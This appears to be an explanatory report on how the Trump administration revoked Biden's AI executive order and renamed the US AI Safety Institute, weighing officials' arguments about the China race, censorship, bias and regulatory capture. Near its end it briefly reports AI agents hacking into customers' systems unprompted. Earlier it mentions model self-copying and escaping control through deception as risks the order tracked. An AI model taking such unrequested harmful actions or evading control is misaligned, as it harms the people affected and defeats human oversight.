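# How the Trump administration justified dismantling or recasting AI safety institutions

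## The institutions Trump inherited and what his administration changed

When Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025, the federal government's work on AI safety rested mainly on an executive order and the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small testing and standards office in the Commerce Department. Joe Biden's administration had created both in the autumn of 2023. Trump revoked the order on his first day. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the institute but removed "safety" from its name. Officials argued that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead in AI, and that safety policy was being used to advance censorship, ideology and the interests of large companies. They also kept part of the safety work and expanded it in 2026.

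AI safety means work to find and reduce harm from AI systems, but people in this dispute use the term for quite different harms. Some mean hiring software that discriminates against Black applicants, while others mean a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen. Biden's executive order covered both, which made it easy to attack the whole order by objecting to one part.

In this report, dismantling means ending an order, a legal duty or a body, while recasting means keeping a body or policy but giving it a new name or mandate. A reason for one does not necessarily justify the other. For example, the objection that companies had to file too many reports does not explain why a testing office needs a new name.

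### What the Biden order required

The White House's *Executive Order 14110*, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. It opens with eight principles. The first concerns testing for dangers in areas such as biotechnology and cybersecurity, and others concern workers' bargaining rights, discrimination, consumer protection and privacy. Much of the rest assigns tasks to federal agencies, with deadlines. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, therefore classes the order as applying mainly to government, not to the private sector.

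The main direct demand on companies was a reporting duty. Biden told the secretary of commerce to impose it within 90 days under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. The duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Biden's drafters gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block such uses.

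Nobody can tell whether a model will have those abilities before training it, so the drafters used computing power as a proxy until the Commerce Department could write better criteria. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

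A developer above the threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training runs, its defenses against theft, and who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and anything it had done in response to poor results. Until the government had written standards for such tests, the reports had to include anything the company had learned about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the possibility that a model could copy itself. The reporting provisions set no minimum score and gave officials no power to delay a model's release.

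Other provisions placed no immediate obligations on companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and a generative AI supplement to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from early 2023. Companies could ignore both. Biden also told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models, and told agencies to work toward making some safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure. Those two instructions could have become binding law for private firms, but only after further steps.

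### A testing office without enforcement powers

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced AISI in the same week as the order, while Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, was in Britain for an international summit on AI safety. The institute was to support the duties Biden had just given the department. Its tasks were to help develop standards for testing models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could evaluate new risks. Raimondo put it inside NIST and, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, chose Elizabeth Kelly as its first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer.

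The U.S. AI Safety Institute was cheap by federal standards. Congress gave it an initial $10 million for fiscal year 2024, which two Republican and two Democratic senators welcomed in *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024). That was well under one percent of the budget of its parent agency, NIST, which had about 3,400 staff and just over $1.6 billion a year, according to Kowatek's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million*, a repost of a March 2024 news story. The same story reported that NIST's offices had black mold and a leaking roof.

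AISI could not license a model, fine a developer or block a release, and it relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI signed formal agreements with it in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a partly machine-written reference page. The page also gives the membership of the institute's outside consortium as more than 280. NIST's news archive lists two joint evaluations with the British AI Safety Institute from that period. Both were pre-release tests, in which government staff examine a model before the public can use it.

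AISI's testing already leaned toward national security before Trump took office. In November 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced a testing group chaired by AISI, with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. Its subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities. The list did not mention discrimination, which is the subject of an entire principle in Biden's order. Complaints about the politics of "AI safety" therefore apply more to the order than to this part of the institute's work.

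### The first changes, January to March 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled a long list of his predecessor's acts. The AI order is item 59, between one on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. Trump later put the total at 78 in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The reasons he gave at the start of the January order concern diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism", and AI appears in the document only in the title of Biden's order.

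Trump gave reasons specific to AI three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He wrote that existing AI policies acted as barriers to American innovation, and that the country must build systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order made it national policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI, for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It does not contain the word "safety" or any example of a product or company that Biden's order had held back.

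The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), is blunter. It accuses Biden of "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" and of "imposing government control over AI development and deployment". "Control" overstates the reporting duty, since a company that filed its reports still made every decision about training and release. The word better fits Biden's instruction to work toward mandatory guidelines for critical infrastructure, which was a step toward regulation, though it had not yet produced any.

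The fact sheet also credits the order of 23 January with revoking the Biden order, which is a mistake. Trump's own letter to the Speaker of the House, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), shows that the order of 20 January did so. The administration therefore ended the Biden order first and published its AI-specific case afterward, in the order of 23 January. This sequence is weak evidence about the administration's sincerity, because the fact sheet describes the revocation as a promise kept, and a president who has promised to cancel something need not argue for it again on the day.

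Revoking the earlier order was a clear case of dismantling, because it removed the agencies' deadlines and the presidential instruction behind the reporting duty. It did not undo what agencies had already done under that order. In his order of 23 January, Trump told three advisers to review all of those actions and identify any that stood in the way of the new policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind them. He also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies govern and buy AI. This was recasting, since the government was to keep such rules but change their contents.

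The Trump administration also dismantled Homeland Security's AI safety board, a panel of outside and government experts that Biden had ordered the department to create to advise on AI in critical infrastructure. On 20 January the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees in a letter obtained by Reuters, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then ended the board itself and seven other bodies, including a tribal advisory council and a data privacy committee, with effect from 7 March. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* also records the board's termination that month. The legal basis was a general order to shrink the federal bureaucracy, and the department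 offered no argument about AI for ending the board.

Evidence on the departures from AISI and NIST in the same weeks is thinner. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute*, another partly machine-written reference, reports that Kelly left in February 2025 and that layoffs at NIST affected 73 people. That was about two percent of the parent agency's earlier staff, and the figure does not show how many of them worked at the institute. By June, slides from NIST (2025) listed acting heads for its finance, legal, communications technology and standards coordination offices, among others. That suggests considerable turnover, though agencies appoint acting heads for many reasons. The departures belong with recasting because they did not end a body or function outright, but the institute had already lost the director who built it when it later received a new mandate.

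### The officials

Trump's order of 23 January 2025 assigned three men to write a national AI plan within 180 days. *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy*, a newsletter article from that month, identifies them by office. Michael Kratsios, formerly a managing director at the data company Scale AI, was assistant to the president for science and technology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, held the new post of special advisor for AI and cryptocurrency. Michael Waltz was national security advisor, but he left the post in May, before the plan came out in July as America's AI Action Plan.

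J.D. Vance, vice president since 20 January 2025, gave the administration's first major speech on AI at a summit in Paris that February. Lutnick became commerce secretary the same month, which put NIST and AISI under him. He was still secretary on 13 August 2026, when Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to him to complain about turnover at the former AISI. By Khanna's account, Collin Burns lost the directorship four days after starting in April 2026, and Chris Fall resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was then the center's acting head.

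### Three names for one office

In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan to keep "safety" in the institute's name and an early draft announcement that left its responsibilities largely the same. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported that on 3 June Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a mandate that stressed innovation and national security.

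Observers disagreed from the start about how much had changed. The trade outlet reported in its headline that Commerce was ditching safety. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that favors AI oversight, MacKenzie saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The organizational facts support MacKenzie's view. The center stayed inside NIST and kept testing models under voluntary agreements, and NIST wrote in its own note on the change that Lutnick "re-established" the institute. The inter-agency testing group from November 2024 also continued, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. The institute was recast rather than dismantled, but the new mandate did change its purpose, and continuity of staff work alone doesn't show that the change was small.

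The testing office took its latest name in autumn 2026 as part of a change of vocabulary across the government. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" at the end of September. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, noted that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. NIST's general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), shows a revision on 30 September 2026. The testing office's current description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the statement of purpose from NIST's June 2025 slides almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The office is still industry's main point of contact for testing, and its agreements with developers are still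 voluntary.

- **November 2023 to June 2025:** US AI Safety Institute (AISI)
- **June 2025 to autumn 2026:** Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)
- **Since autumn 2026:** Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)

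## The argument that safety work would cost the United States the AI race

The most general reason officials gave for these changes was that the United States is in a race with China and cannot afford to slow down. They made the case in pieces, across speeches, posts and policy documents. It comes to four premises:

1. AI is a race, and the United States has one main rival in it, China.
2. The country that leads will set the world's standards and gain economic and military power.
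3. Safety rules, and a cautious attitude more generally, slow the leader down.
4. The dangers that safety work guards against are too speculative to justify the delay.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. A person can believe that the race is real and that winning it matters a great deal, and still think that a small testing office does almost nothing to slow the country down.

### Vance's speech in Paris

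Vance gave the best-known version of the argument on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The summit was the third in an international series that began in Britain in 2023 with a meeting on AI safety. The European Union's AI Act, the world's first comprehensive AI law, had taken effect the previous August. More than 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration in Paris calling for AI to be safe, transparent and trustworthy. The United States did not sign it, according to *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times.

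Vance (2025) opened *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* by saying that his subject would be AI opportunity rather than safety. He then made four points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States the partner of choice for other countries; excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off; AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship; and the administration would steer AI toward creating jobs for American workers. Only the point about regulation bears directly on safety rules.

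Critics and supporters both remember Vance's line "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In context, it was partly about energy. Vance had just complained that America's friends were deindustrializing and driving reliable power off their grids, and he then said that building power plants and chip factories would win the AI future.

At the end, Vance described holding a saber that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones, and he compared AI to them. He added that "focus matters" but that he did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". Vance was arguing about priorities, not denying that AI could be dangerous, though he never said which safety concerns should remain.

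Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, tried to fill that gap the same day. In *Emergency blog post*, he read the speech as leaving room for very light rules aimed at the most extreme risks, by elimination, since Vance had played down the others. That is a fair reading of the concession, but it rests on what Vance left out, and he proposed no such rule.

### A race with one rival

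In Paris, Vance spoke of "authoritarian regimes" that steal AI and export cheap, subsidized technology, but he never named China. Kratsios was more direct two months later in Austin, Texas, in his first public remarks after the Senate confirmed him. He complained that America had grown complacent (Kratsios, 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat*). Mathews (2025) reported in *Trump’s tech and science policy chief* that he also accused the Biden administration of leading with a "spirit of fear". On China, he said it was time to "stop helping a rival catch up with us in that race", according to The Washington Times (2025).

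His remedy was strict export controls and know-your-customer rules, which require sellers to check who is buying. Biden's order had called for a similar check on the foreign customers of American cloud providers. People can therefore cite the race to argue for or against a regulation, depending on whom it slows down.

The fullest official statement is the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who had taken over as national security advisor, signed its introduction. They wrote that the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and must win it as it won the space race. The comparison is imperfect because the moon landing was a clear finish line, and the introduction gives no equivalent for AI. If the race has no end, it can be used to justify putting off caution indefinitely.

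The argument also depends on the size of the American lead. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, told an audience in New Delhi that American AI services were more capable and cost-effective than competitors for nearly every application. A country that far ahead can absorb a short delay more easily than one that is level with its rivals. Officials could reply that the lead exists only because nobody slowed American development. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from a think tank that favors light regulation, points to the Chinese company DeepSeek as a wake-up call. That worry seems reasonable, but whether it counts against a particular safety measure depends on how much delay the measure causes.

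### What the leader would win

According to the Action Plan's introduction, the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Few of the critics dispute the benefits. Brundage, for one, welcomed Vance's promise to protect American AI and chips from theft.

The claim about standards is weaker, and Vance gave the best counterexample. In Paris he complained at length that American companies have to obey the Digital Services Act and the GDPR, the European Union's laws on online content and data privacy. Europe could impose those rules without leading the technology industry because American companies wanted to sell in its market. The claim holds up better for technical standards, which tend to spread with the products that use them.

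Officials wanted American standards to spread through exports rather than treaties. On 24 September 2025, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as NBC News reported in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. In a statement to a UN committee on disarmament that year, the United States called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive". In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that AI governance must be local because it has to serve particular people, and that a technology under centralized control will not spread. In the same speech, he announced a federal initiative on standards for AI agents and offered other countries American chips, models and financing.

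This strategy is coherent, and a government can reject a world regulator while still supporting shared tests and warnings between governments. But the strategy also works against one of the administration's own goals. When the United States stayed out of the Paris declaration and China signed it, Beijing could present itself as the cooperative power. The Action Plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, which is harder to do from outside an agreement.

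### Did safety work slow anyone down?

The Action Plan's passage on red tape calls for a private sector "unencumbered" by bureaucracy and says that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This objection concerns rules that might have followed the order, and neither this passage nor the introduction names a model or product that the order or AISI held up. The passage's first recommendation, published six months after Trump revoked the order, is to ask businesses and the public which current federal regulations hinder AI.

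AISI had no power to delay a release, but cooperating with it took staff time, and a company might choose to wait for test results. The administration could evidently accept these burdens, since in June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most capable models for voluntary government review up to 30 days before giving trusted partners access.

The timing also counts against the stronger claim that safety work would lose the United States the race. Biden's order was in force for almost fifteen months. Three weeks after it ended, Vance told the Paris audience that the United States "is the leader in AI" and credited the country's "open regulatory environment". The country had evidently kept both its lead and its openness under the order. American companies might have been further ahead without it, but nobody can observe that directly.

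All the burdensome laws Vance cited were European, and his case against those is much stronger. Smaller companies face GDPR compliance costs, and he said some block European users. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, partly agreed with him at the same summit. She said AI "has to be safe" and needs public confidence, but that Europe also had to cut red tape. Vance's speech grouped binding European law and a voluntary American testing office under "safety", but evidence about laws backed by fines is of little use in judging the testing office.

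In defending Vance, R Street offers a way to connect safety work to losing the AI race. It argues that Biden's documents treated AI mainly as a danger to avoid, and that this attitude produces ever more precautionary rules. It says Europe took this approach and ended up with few leading technology companies, and that authoritarian governments will fill the gap if Western firms weaken. This is the best case for the administration because it doesn't depend on finding a particular model that was delayed. The harm could include companies that were never started, which would leave no evidence.

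Still, R Street dates Europe's failure to the past quarter-century, and the AI Act had been in effect for only six months. That failure therefore had mostly other causes, which could include older digital laws but also fragmented markets and scarce venture capital.

Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, praised Vance for moving the conversation beyond safety and raised the more practical concern that Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia were considering European-style AI laws. Voluntary federal guidance can become a template for mandatory state law, and Biden's instruction on critical infrastructure also pointed toward mandatory rules. This is a good reason to cancel the instruction but a poor one to object to testing, since Richards also wanted new rules to be "risk-based", which requires somebody to measure the risks.

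The Action Plan's section on adoption is even more awkward for this argument, because it blames slow progress partly on missing safety standards. The plan, which is the administration's own strategy for winning the race, says the bottleneck today is not necessarily a shortage of models or tools but their "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large, established organizations. It says health care and other critical sectors hold back because they distrust AI or know too little about it, because the rules they face are complicated, and because they have no clear standards for governing AI and reducing its risks.

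Kratsios repeated the point in New Delhi, where he named trust as one of two main limits on American adoption and said that policies safeguarding the public interest were needed to earn it. Before Trump took office, AISI had similarly argued that safety speeds adoption. By September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was making the argument at the White House, where he said "Safety is how trust is earned" while seated beside Trump (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

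This doesn't show that all safety work speeds adoption. A hospital deciding whether to use an AI system wants to know how often it makes mistakes and who is liable for them. It would learn very little from a test of whether the same model could help someone make a nerve agent. Kratsios's own list of what would build trust covered children, censorship, intellectual property and workers, but not weapons or loss of control. The adoption argument therefore supports reliability standards like those NIST writes, while AISI's national security tests have to be justified by the dangers themselves.

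### How speculative are the dangers?

Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that focusing AI policy on "safety and speculative risks" inhibits competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said the world had abandoned out of fear. Sacks has likewise dismissed the predictions of "doomers", the industry's nickname for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe.

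A speculative risk can still be worth guarding against. A precaution is worth taking when the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost. For illustration, if better testing cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in ten thousand, it would be worth $1 billion, a hundred times AISI's initial funding.

Officials could reasonably object that this kind of calculation can justify any precaution if the imagined disaster is large enough, and that losing the lead to China might be a disaster too. This objection is strong against a long halt in development but much weaker against voluntary tests, which put very little of the lead at risk.

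Brundage shared some of Vance's worries about bureaucracy and about companies shaping rules for their own benefit. But he objected that Big Tech was not the only source of warnings about serious risks in the very near term, and he cited an international scientific report that seemed well protected from industry influence. He also noted that company leaders kept raising the alarm even though they had little incentive to do so under this administration. That makes it less likely that the warnings were merely a business strategy, though they could still be wrong.

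The Action Plan, whose introduction Sacks signed, also acknowledges some of these dangers. The introduction calls for "constant vigilance" against misuse and theft, and for monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The disagreement was therefore about which risks deserved attention and how much, even when officials spoke as though "safety" as a whole were a mistake.

Some of the risks became less speculative in 2026. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters story from 29 September, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed AI agents hacking into customers' systems without being told to. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing development would be good. The intrusions show AI systems taking harmful actions that nobody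 had asked for, though they don't show that AI will kill everyone, as some researchers were then warning it would.

### Trump's refusal to slow down in autumn 2026

The incidents revived calls for a slowdown, this time from inside the industry. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the United States to coordinate with China on the pace of AI development, according to Fortune's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that Trump and Xi Jinping could win a Nobel Peace Prize for a deal. Trump answered in a post on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

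On 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He likened fears about AI to what he called "hoaxes", such as global warming, and said that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". He gave the same reason for not working with Beijing: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, argued against both a moratorium and heavy regulation, saying that "we'll lose the race to China".

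Johnson's warning makes sense if the United States slows down alone, but Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were asking for both countries to slow down together. If they slowed at the same rate, the gap between them would not close. To reject that proposal, Trump needed to argue something more, such as that China would cheat or that nobody could verify a deal. His remark about not opening up is a good objection to sharing technology, but pausing together need not involve sharing any. Fortune reported that the calls came across in China as an American attempt to preserve its lead, which is nearly the opposite of Trump's complaint.

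China's position supported Trump's argument better than his own reasoning did. On the day of his post, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". Whatever its merits, a joint slowdown was not possible that September because China was unwilling. China did not refuse all cooperation, though, since Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

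Trump still opposed restrictions on 19 November, when he and Xi met again at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump no longer spoke as if the dangers were all a hoax. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. He then promised to oppose anything that would "control and stifle" it.

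## The arguments about censorship, ideology and protection of large companies

Officials also made three charges against safety policy that did not depend on competition with China. They said that safety rules protect large companies from competitors, that the government had used such rules to censor, and that left-wing politics had entered AI systems. Officials often combined these charges. In Paris, Vance warned in a single sentence about "massive players" that want to use AI to "censor or control users' thoughts". But the charges concern different conduct by different people, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

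### Do safety rules serve large companies?

Regulatory capture happens when established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Without naming any company, Vance told the Paris audience that the people who demand the most aggressive regulation very often already have an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

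A rule that costs every developer $5 million a year would barely affect Google but might bankrupt a start-up. Large developers had also asked for strict rules. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI recommended to a Senate subcommittee that the government create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability, and Microsoft endorsed licensing the same month. Licensing especially favours incumbents, because a new company cannot compete until a regulator lets it. Altman said he did not want to slow down smaller companies, but a threshold that exempts them today would still apply to any that grew large enough to threaten OpenAI.

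Congress never enacted that proposal, and AISI issued no licences. Still, AISI's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI offered those companies a chance to influence the government's tests and advertise their cooperation. That is a reason to keep the testers independent and to invite smaller firms to take part, and it applies equally to the renamed office.

Government testing also helps officials answer Vance's question, because officials without their own experts have to take a company's word if it exaggerates a danger to win favorable rules. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) made a related case for AISI, arguing that governments have a responsibility to give AI companies the right financial incentives to build trustworthy systems.

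### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a post in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Sacks's complaint was about state laws rather than federal testing. He called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

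Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's full reply in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei defended Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols for frontier models. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company would prefer a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

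The exemption is strong evidence against the claim that SB 53 hurts start-ups, but weaker evidence against regulatory capture in general, because Anthropic's main competitors are not start-ups. Anthropic already published safety protocols, so the law required fewer changes from it than from a large rival that had none. Restrictions on open models, which anyone can download, would also help Anthropic commercially, because it sells access to closed ones. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) calls Anthropic an "ardent opponent" of open-source AI.

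None of this shows that Anthropic's warnings are insincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, interpreted Sacks's core claim as being that talk of AI safety is "a mere commercial tactic", and called this convenient for people who want faster development. A company can profit from a rule it sincerely believes in, and the rule can be good or bad either way. Similarly, Sacks's own background in the start-up world he was defending doesn't refute his argument.

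His word "principally" is harder to defend. Anthropic had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but Amodei pointed out that the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. One company can hardly be the main reason for such a lopsided vote.

Several other major companies, by contrast, complained about a patchwork of state rules in their submissions for the Action Plan, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The plan's proposal to limit federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules closely matched what they had asked for. Vance's question applies equally here, since an incumbent can benefit when a rule is removed as well as when one is created.

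The argument that regulation protects large companies is a serious objection to licensing and to any rule so expensive that only large firms can comply. It doesn't apply to voluntary tests for dangerous capabilities, and it has almost nothing to do with fairness or content.

### Lutnick's claim about censorship

Lutnick gave censorship as a reason for renaming AISI. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that people had long imposed censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security". He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". AISI could not issue regulations, so only the charge of censorship could apply to it, and Lutnick did not identify any model, company or opinion that AISI had restricted.

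Republicans had long made that complaint about social media, accusing Biden's officials of pressing companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over this lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. In Paris, Vance complained about EU rules on "so-called misinformation". He said that protecting a child from a predator online is quite different from keeping an adult away from an opinion the government dislikes. Both complaints raise serious concerns about free speech, but neither involves government tests of AI models.

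One of AISI's original tasks, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, comes close to the subject of censorship. Labels based on such standards add information without removing any, though a critic might worry that websites would use them to suppress posts. The Trump administration kept similar work. In slides from March, NIST (2026) listed among its assignments possibly turning its deepfake evaluation program into a formal guideline.

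The censorship charge better fits the supplement on generative AI that NIST published in July 2024 at Biden's request, which covers false information and hateful content among many other risks. Someone who thinks the government should not advise companies about misinformation could fairly object to it. But NIST openly presented false information as a risk in its own right, not "under the guise of national security".

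When testers measure whether a model gives out dangerous instructions, they encourage its developer to make it refuse questions about pathogens or software flaws. These refusals restrict information for the sake of national security, and they sometimes frustrate legitimate researchers. Lutnick's words would fit security testing best if they referred to these refusals. But he cannot have meant this, because in his own statement he tells the renamed center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

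Kratsios gave a very different account of what had gone wrong. In July 2025 he told a technology trade group that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and used the safety institute to run "x-risk evals", meaning tests for threats to humanity's existence, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He wanted NIST to go "back to basics", define what a good evaluation looks like, and let industry run the evaluations. That division of work is reasonable, but his account is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's, since tests for existential risks are not a way of policing opinions. Lutnick had also praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing that January, saying the agency had "some of the greatest scientists in the world", as Fortune (2025) reported.

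Lutnick's charge would be a strong objection to content work if officials had pressed developers to block lawful opinions. Without an example of such pressure, the charge doesn't count against anything AISI is known to have done, including its tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Ideological bias in AI models

Vance had a much better example for the charge of ideological bias. He mocked image generators that had shown George Washington as Black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. The best-known case was in February 2024, when Google's chatbot Gemini produced Asian Vikings, Black Nazis and Native American popes (George Mason University, 2025). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not made proper exceptions for historical scenes, and it soon paused the feature. Vance was right to call this ridiculous, because users who wanted a picture of the past got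 a false one.

But Google made that choice itself. Biden's order discussed discrimination at length but did not tell developers how to depict historical figures, and AISI was a few months old and had not yet signed its first testing agreements. The episode is a good argument against tuning models for diversity without regard to accuracy, and also an argument for more testing, since a few dozen historical prompts would probably have revealed the problem before release.

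The administration extended its opposition to "ideological bias" to AISI's research program. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent the institute's outside partners a new research agreement. It no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of them, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that Trump's directive against such bias had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their partners by April.

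The view that fairness research is political is a reason to remove "AI fairness" but not "AI safety", because a test of whether a model can help plan a cyberattack has no political content. In 2026, NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its partners' consortium. FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name* reports that the AI Safety Institute Consortium became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which kept some of its earlier work under a changed scope.

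Britain separated AI security from questions of bias and speech more cleanly. In February 2025, its government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as an article in Tech Policy Press noted. The Trump administration could easily have done the same, since the US AISI already focused on security. Instead, it gave the renamed office the new political task of testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship.

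### The proposed changes to the AI Risk Management Framework

The Action Plan extended the campaign against bias to NIST's voluntary AI risk framework. It told NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", in the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). CSET noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. The 2024 supplement does discuss them, so the instruction may have referred to that document. The executive summary of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) refers to the environment and sustainability, but not to climate change.

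NIST does mention diversity in the framework's core, where it advises organizations to give priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they map, measure and manage AI risks. This advice is about who does that work, so deleting it would not directly change what any chatbot says. People can reasonably disagree about whether a more varied team notices more problems, or whether a measurement agency should give advice on staffing at all.

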